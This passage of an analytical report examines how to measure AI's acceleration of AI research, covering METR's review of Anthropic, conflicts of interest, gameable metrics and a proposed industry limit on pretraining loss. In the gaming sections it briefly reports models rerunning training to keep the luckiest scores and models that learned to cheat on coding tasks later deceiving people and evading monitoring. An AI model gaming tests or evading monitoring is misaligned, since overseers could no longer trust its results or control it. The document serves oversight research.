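The other baseline, A, can be read in two ways. It could mean the old trend continued, in which case a factor of 2 is enough. Or it could mean the pace Anthropic would have today without AI's help, including any gains from hiring or new training methods. On that reading, if AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, then it sped up progress by a factor of only 1.67.

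| Share of the increase due to AI | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace needed for AI to double progress |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 80% | 2.67 |
| 50% | Impossible at any pace |

If AI was already making progress 20% faster before October 2025, a factor of 2 would satisfy the stricter reading too, but a 20% speedup would be a lot for the coding tools of 2024 and early 2025.

Cotra's conclusion therefore follows from METR's central estimates only on the looser reading. Better data would help, but Anthropic could remove much of the disagreement just by explaining which baseline it uses and what it has measured for B.

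News reports and commentary have already blurred these distinctions. AP (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a summary that omits how much of the change came from AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that additional research labor has already produced a speedup of about 2, though he attributes some of the recent acceleration to AI progress becoming easier. He takes the speedup as evidence against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to keep AI from speeding up research much. A speedup of 1.67 would still be good evidence against the strictest version of that view, though weaker than a doubling.

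### Milestones proposed by outsiders

Cotra's milestones, introduced earlier, are defined by what would happen to research if either the people or the AI were removed. To compare them, let T be the pace of research with people and AI together, H the pace with people alone, and M the pace with AI alone.

| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Net speedup of 2 | T is at least 2 × H |
| Adequacy | M is clearly above zero |
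| Parity | M is at least H |
| Full automation | M is more than 0.75 × T |
| Supremacy | M is more than T |

A large net speedup doesn't require parity. If T is 10, H is 2 and M is 1, AI has made research five times as fast, but the company would still rather lose the machines than the people. Parity can come with a small speedup. If T is 3 and H and M are both 2, either could replace the other, and together they are only 1.5 times as fast as either alone.

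A company can measure T, but to measure H or M it would have to stop using its agents or its people. An outage of its agents gives some evidence about H, though not much once the company has reorganized around them. To learn about M, a company could give agents a research project with its own supply of chips, let them make all the decisions for six months, and give a similar project to a team without AI. If the agents achieved as much as the team, that would be good evidence of parity for that kind of project. It would be weaker evidence about the whole company, because the agents would still be using ideas and software that people elsewhere had produced.

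The six-day shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues were a small version of this test. The agents' failures suggest that agents of mid-2026 were not adequate for open-ended research, but don't suggest the same about optimization, where programs can check each step.

The 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, defines a "superhuman coder" milestone that accounts for computing power. A company reaches it if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. An evaluator could test the speed by timing an agent and that engineer on the same tasks, and could use the computing power each agent needs to calculate how many the company could run. This makes the milestone unusually easy to check, but it covers only coding.

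Davidson asks whether, after full automation, better AI would improve AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power. Evidence for this would be progress that kept speeding up over several generations of models while computing power stayed flat. No leading company is likely to hold its computing power flat for long, so analysts would have to estimate how much of each gain came from new chips. Anthropic's requirement that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration raises much the same question, but Anthropic gives no test for answering it.

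### Whether companies should judge themselves

Companies have the best information about whether a threshold has been met. Outsiders can't see unreleased models' scores, training compute or most interviews unless the company agrees, and even during METR's eleven-week review Anthropic could decline individual requests. Company staff also know sooner. METR didn't publish its verdict on the July 15 models until November 5, by which time Anthropic's employees were using newer ones.

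According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. This argument has some merit, because if rapid acceleration is dangerous, publishing those details could increase the danger. Anthropic also points out that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for this kind of outside review.

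The argument against is mainly about conflicts of interest. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. But the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, McCandlish, make the final decision on a risk report. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and interprets it where judgment is needed. A report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, only when it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI makes the extra risk small.

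The policy's main check also starts late. Full outside review is mandatory only if a report is significantly redacted and Anthropic has already concluded that a model crosses the AI research threshold. It isn't required when Anthropic concludes that a model falls below the threshold, though a mistake there is the greater worry. The Trust can request a review earlier, but Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't done so for the August report. That report did include a review by Claude, but this was hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

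METR reviewed the report under terms that changed over time. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, but did neither. For the November assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a conclusion less favorable than Anthropic's, which is better evidence of its independence than the review terms are.

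This arrangement addresses most of the confidentiality argument, because Anthropic's good reason for keeping its training methods from competitors doesn't apply to an evaluator bound to secrecy. Redwood Research had suggested something similar in April, asking Anthropic to either publish its model of the speedup or let third parties review it privately. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence, which would let people outside the company see it without the company's permission.

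Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until a law requires this, a company can end a review by withdrawing access. METR's assessment covered only one company, and no outsider has published a comparable check of OpenAI's research intern.

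## Which measures are hard to game

A company that judges its own progress can also choose which numbers to publish, and some numbers are much easier to inflate than others. Gaming a measure means raising it without raising net speedup. If a high number would bring restrictions, as it could under Anthropic's threshold, the company is tempted instead to lower the number without slowing its research.

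Some gaming is deliberate, and both people and AI systems can do it. In InnovationEval, for example, models reran their training and kept the luckiest scores. Honest people can also deceive themselves, even when they have nothing to gain. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

A measure can also become less reliable gradually, as people treat it as a target and put their effort into whatever it counts. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A discussion in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* gives an example from AI training. Developers trained a model to write summaries that would score well with a second model, which predicted human ratings. At first the summaries improved. With more training, the predicted ratings stayed high, but real people rated the summaries poorly because the text had started to look like gibberish.

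A simple model shows how this can happen to a company's statistics. Suppose each project's measured result is its real value plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves. Then

expected real advantage = measured advantage × v² ÷ (v² + e²)

where v is how widely real value varies between projects and e is how widely the error varies. If they vary equally, a project that measures ten points above average is really about five points better. If people then find ways to push up the count, and the error comes to vary twice as widely, the same ten points are worth only two.

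The remedy depends on the cause. An auditor can catch invented numbers but would find nothing wrong with a padded code count, because every line exists. Preventing self-deception requires a measurement that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, such as a timer. Drift is harder to stop, because people put more effort into raising a measure when it matters more to them.

### Five tests for a measure

A milestone should be defined before anyone knows the result. Livermore couldn't adjust the National Academies' definition of ignition, but OpenAI announced its research intern without saying which statistics would have counted against the claim. Choosing the statistics afterward can mislead people even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a company tracks 20 unrelated indicators, AI affects none of them, and each has a 5% chance of rising impressively by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 −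 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the company is most likely to publicize that one. Analysts face a similar problem when they choose which curve to fit to their data. To limit it, Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of its four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted data that hadn't been used to fit it.

A measure should count every attempt, including failures. Chan and colleagues expect organizations to publish strong results on tests of AI research ability for marketing and recruiting, and warn that weak results may go unreported. Attempts also go missing when people refuse to take part. METR's second trial lost many of the programmers who relied on AI most, which probably made its estimate of the speedup too low.

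Outsiders should be able to repeat the measurement. Anyone with eight suitable GPUs can check the latest NanoGPT speedrun record in a few minutes, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its staff poll. Outsiders can run most benchmarks on public models, but not on the newer ones that companies use internally.

A measure is hard to game when faking a result takes about as much work as achieving it. Lines of code are easy to game because an agent can write 10,000 useless lines for $2, assuming ten tokens per line and $20 per million tokens. A NanoGPT speed record is much harder to fake because the program has to really train the model faster to survive repeated runs.

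A measure can pass all these tests and still be only loosely related to research output. OpenAI's agent-workdays, for example, include time in which an agent achieves nothing. Measures close to output, however, are affected by more than AI. The pace at which a company's models improve is about as close as a measure can get, but it also depends on chips, staff and training methods, so a rise in it may have little to do with AI.

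### Eight measures compared

In the table, "cost curves" compare how people and agents perform per dollar, as METR's expenditure horizon does. "Unseen-method tests", such as InnovationEval, measure whether a model can match a discovery it hasn't read about.

| Measure | Fixed in advance? | All attempts count? | Outsiders can repeat it? | Costly to fake? | Close to research output? | Cheapest way to inflate it |
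|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code volume | No | Yes | Only for public code | No | No | Have agents write longer code |
| Token spending | No | Yes | No | No | No | Raise the list price of tokens |
| Benchmark scores | Yes | Seldom | For public models | Partly | Partly | Train the model on similar tasks |
| Self-reports | Seldom | No | No | No | Partly | Ask about speed instead of value |
| Randomized trials | Yes | Not if people refuse to join | Yes, at a high price | Yes | For the tasks chosen | Choose tasks that suit AI |
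| Cost curves | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | For problems with a clear score | Assume that human work costs more |
| Unseen-method tests | Yes | If graders read the logs | Until the method leaks | Yes | Yes | Let the model see the method |
| Capability indices | Partly | Seldom | For public models | Partly | Yes, but AI may not be the cause | Tune models to the benchmarks in the index |

OpenAI can inflate its reported token spending because it values its researchers' tokens at its own list prices. If it doubled those prices, the reported spending would double even if nobody worked any differently.

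Self-reports do badly on most of the tests, and they can overstate or understate how much AI helps. Chan and colleagues point out that people may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they expect more. If AI takes over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of the task as part of their job and leave the time saved out of their answers. For example, a survey could easily miss the hours that OpenAI's researchers no longer spend getting help with broken experiments.

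A randomized trial is hard to fake once it starts, so an organizer who wants to inflate the result would mainly do so beforehand, by choosing favorable tasks. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a team's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, the measured speedup is 1.33 in a fair sample, but 2 if the organizer picks only the tasks that AI helps with. Chan and colleagues say that some tasks inherently suit people working with AI and others suit AI alone, so they want studies to cover a wide range of tasks. Publishing the task list would let readers judge whether the choice was fair.

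Cost curves have a similar weakness because they depend on an assumed price for human work, which strongly affected METR's expenditure horizons. An evaluator can reduce this problem by setting that price before running any agents.

Capability indices protect against some gaming because they combine many benchmarks. Training a model for one test barely changes an index of 37 benchmarks, though training for most of them would. The analyst's choices are harder to guard against. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, unlike degrees Celsius, which always represent the same amount of warming. The choice of scale can make an acceleration appear or disappear, so analysts need to fix both the list of benchmarks and the method of analysis in advance.

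### Five indirect measures from GovAI

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organization GovAI, proposed fourteen metrics in March 2026. Five are based on a company's resources and working habits, and track the extent of automation or the pace of progress. Each of these five can also change for reasons unrelated to automation.

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | What else could cause it |
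|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | A given score takes much less computing power than a year ago | Better data, or methods that happen to work better in larger training runs |
| Researcher time | People spend more of their time directing and checking AI | A change in the company's priorities |
| Headcount | The company needs fewer researchers | Funding, the job market or a new strategy |
| Distribution of compute | A larger share goes to running models for the company's own work | Models that write more tokens for each task |
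| Capital share | Computing power takes up more of the research budget | More expensive chips or lower pay |

Compute efficiency is the closest of the five measures to research output. Chan and colleagues warn that it doesn't show how good the best models can get, since reaching 50% on a test could take less computing power every year while the top score stays at 75%. The result also depends on which computing power is counted. Suppose a company's small model reaches a score with 1 unit of computing power where last year's model needed 10, but it learned from text that a larger model used 5 units to write. The gain is tenfold if the company leaves out those 5 units and 1.7-fold if it includes them.

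A company would track researchers' time with software that recognizes what is on their screens and sorts it into categories such as writing code or reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues consider a shift toward working with AI to be strong evidence of automation, but it isn't evidence of speedup. In the earlier example of the twelve agents, the researcher spent seven of eleven days instructing agents and checking their reports. The software would have recorded 64% of her time as work with AI, even though working with AI made the project finish a day late. The software would also miss any thinking she did away from her desk.

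Headcount may even rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while AI can do most of a job but not all of it. A company might then cut researchers only when automation is nearly complete. Chan and colleagues want companies to leave product, marketing and legal staff out of the count and to report each research team separately. That would make it harder to change the total by moving people between job titles.

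Measuring how a company distributes its compute requires equally careful categories. Reinforcement learning involves running a model many times, so a company could count the same chips as "training" or as "running models" and change the measured distribution without changing its research.

Capital share is compute spending divided by all AI R&D spending. A company that spends $10 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 83%. If chip prices doubled and it bought the same number, its share would rise to 91% with no more automation. If competition for staff doubled the other costs instead, the share would fall to 71%, even if agents were taking over more of the work.

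Headcount and capital share would be risky to lie about, because they come from payrolls and invoices that accountants already check. But they measure research output only indirectly. Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics together, since each can make up for another's weaknesses. This helps only if the metrics don't all change for the same reason, unrelated to AI automation. A large investment could raise a company's capital share, give it more chips for running agents and improve its efficiency through larger training runs, all in the same year.

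Chan and colleagues also recommend that governments collect compute distribution and capital share confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. A company would then gain no publicity from a high figure, though it might still want to report a low one if regulators used the data. Some of this information already appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could check whether the categories stay the same from one report to the next.

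### Perplexity as a speed limit

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. OpenAI had tracked it privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using it to set limits for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, perplexity measures the intelligence that those techniques rely on. Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

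Pachocki reported the logarithm of perplexity, which is the pretraining loss. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, the model at 0.76 gave it 47%, and a model at 0.69 would give it 50%.

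Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

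A limit on loss would account for improvements in training efficiency that the more familiar limit on training compute misses, such as a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. One METR employee, speaking personally in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, preferred perplexity for this reason. Cotra called it a natural measure to set limits around. Mowshowitz agreed that it was useful, though incomplete and hard to compare between companies.

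In Anthropic's December 4 reply, Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but raises three objections to basing a limit on it.

His first objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

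| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The size of this gap in coverage matters because even an incomplete limit could slow progress a good deal. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) examined reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace, so two years of progress would take nearly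 four.

Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold under a real cap, when companies would have no other way to improve their models and would put more effort into later training. The estimate could also be too high, because developers of open models can learn from stronger closed ones, while the leading companies have no stronger models to learn from.

Kaplan also argues that companies could cheat a limit with almost no downside. They would want their loss to look worse than it is, and changes to training could produce a worse figure without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his post. The format of the test can also change the result.

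A change in tokens could easily cause this. Suppose a model divides a passage into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. If the company switched to longer tokens, so that the passage took 230, and the model predicted the passage just as well overall, the average would rise to 200 ÷ 230, or 0.87. That increase of 0.07 is nearly half the difference in loss between GPT-4 and the model that began making mathematical discoveries. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem. But it wouldn't help if a company held back code resembling the test until after pretraining, which would also make the loss look worse.

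The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous because it rewards models for getting high scores by any means that work. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and, according to 凤凰网, evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In 2025, Anthropic also found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring (极客慢生活, 2026, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*). Lorica also notes that companies waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods. They might then rush through the next limit soon after it opened.

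Outsiders also can't check the numbers, which come from each company's own private code. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A limit of 0.70 would therefore mean something different at each company. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks. An evaluator could test every company's models on the same secret set of text and report the loss per character. This would make the results comparable and repeatable, though it wouldn't stop a company from deliberately making its model look worse.

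Kaplan's case against using loss alone is convincing, especially because a worse loss is so easy to fake. But Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements, so the two disagree less than the headlines suggest. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. METR could estimate that speedup only roughly, even after eleven weeks at Anthropic.

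### Measures that nobody has had reason to game

Randomized trials have held up best. METR's 2025 result contradicted the estimates of both the participants and the outside experts, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. When the method later stopped working, METR could see why and whether the error probably made the speedup look too large or too small. But trials are expensive. Paying $150 an hour for 246 two-hour tasks comes to about $74,000, while a Slack poll costs almost nothing.

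Unseen-method tests have held up against a real attempt at gaming, because Epoch AI read the training logs instead of trusting the models' write-ups. But the evidence comes from a single discovery, and the models were trying to raise a score within the test. No company has yet had much to gain from preparing a model for the test in advance. A test also stops being useful once newer models have learned about the method in training.

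Capability indices have stayed informative even though developers have competed on benchmarks for years, but some companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than others. Self-reports and code counts have been the least reliable measures, often without anyone trying to mislead.

Expenditure horizons, pretraining loss and most of GovAI's metrics are largely untested against gaming, because no company's permission to train a model has depended on them. OpenAI's long record of measuring loss comes mostly from years when it used the measure privately to guide its own research, and a distorted figure would only have misled its own staff. If regulators or rival companies adopted a limit based on loss, companies would immediately have a reason to distort the figure.

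A measure can also become easier to game while its definition stays the same. A large increase in code used to be hard to fake because people had to write most of the lines, but coding agents can now add lines with almost no human effort.
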